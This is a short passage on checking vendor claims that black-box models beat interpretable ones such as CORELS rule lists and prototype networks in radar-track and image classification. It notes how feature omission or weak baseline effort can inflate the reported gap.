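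Such a proof covers only the features that the supplier chose. If the supplier leaves out the number of sharp turns in a radar track, CORELS will find the best rule list without it, and the black box may look better by comparison than it should. An independent team working from the raw tracks could check for this. The problem is worse for image networks, because training a prototype network doesn't prove that it is the best one possible. A large reported gap on imagery may therefore reflect too little effort by the supplier to improve the prototype network.
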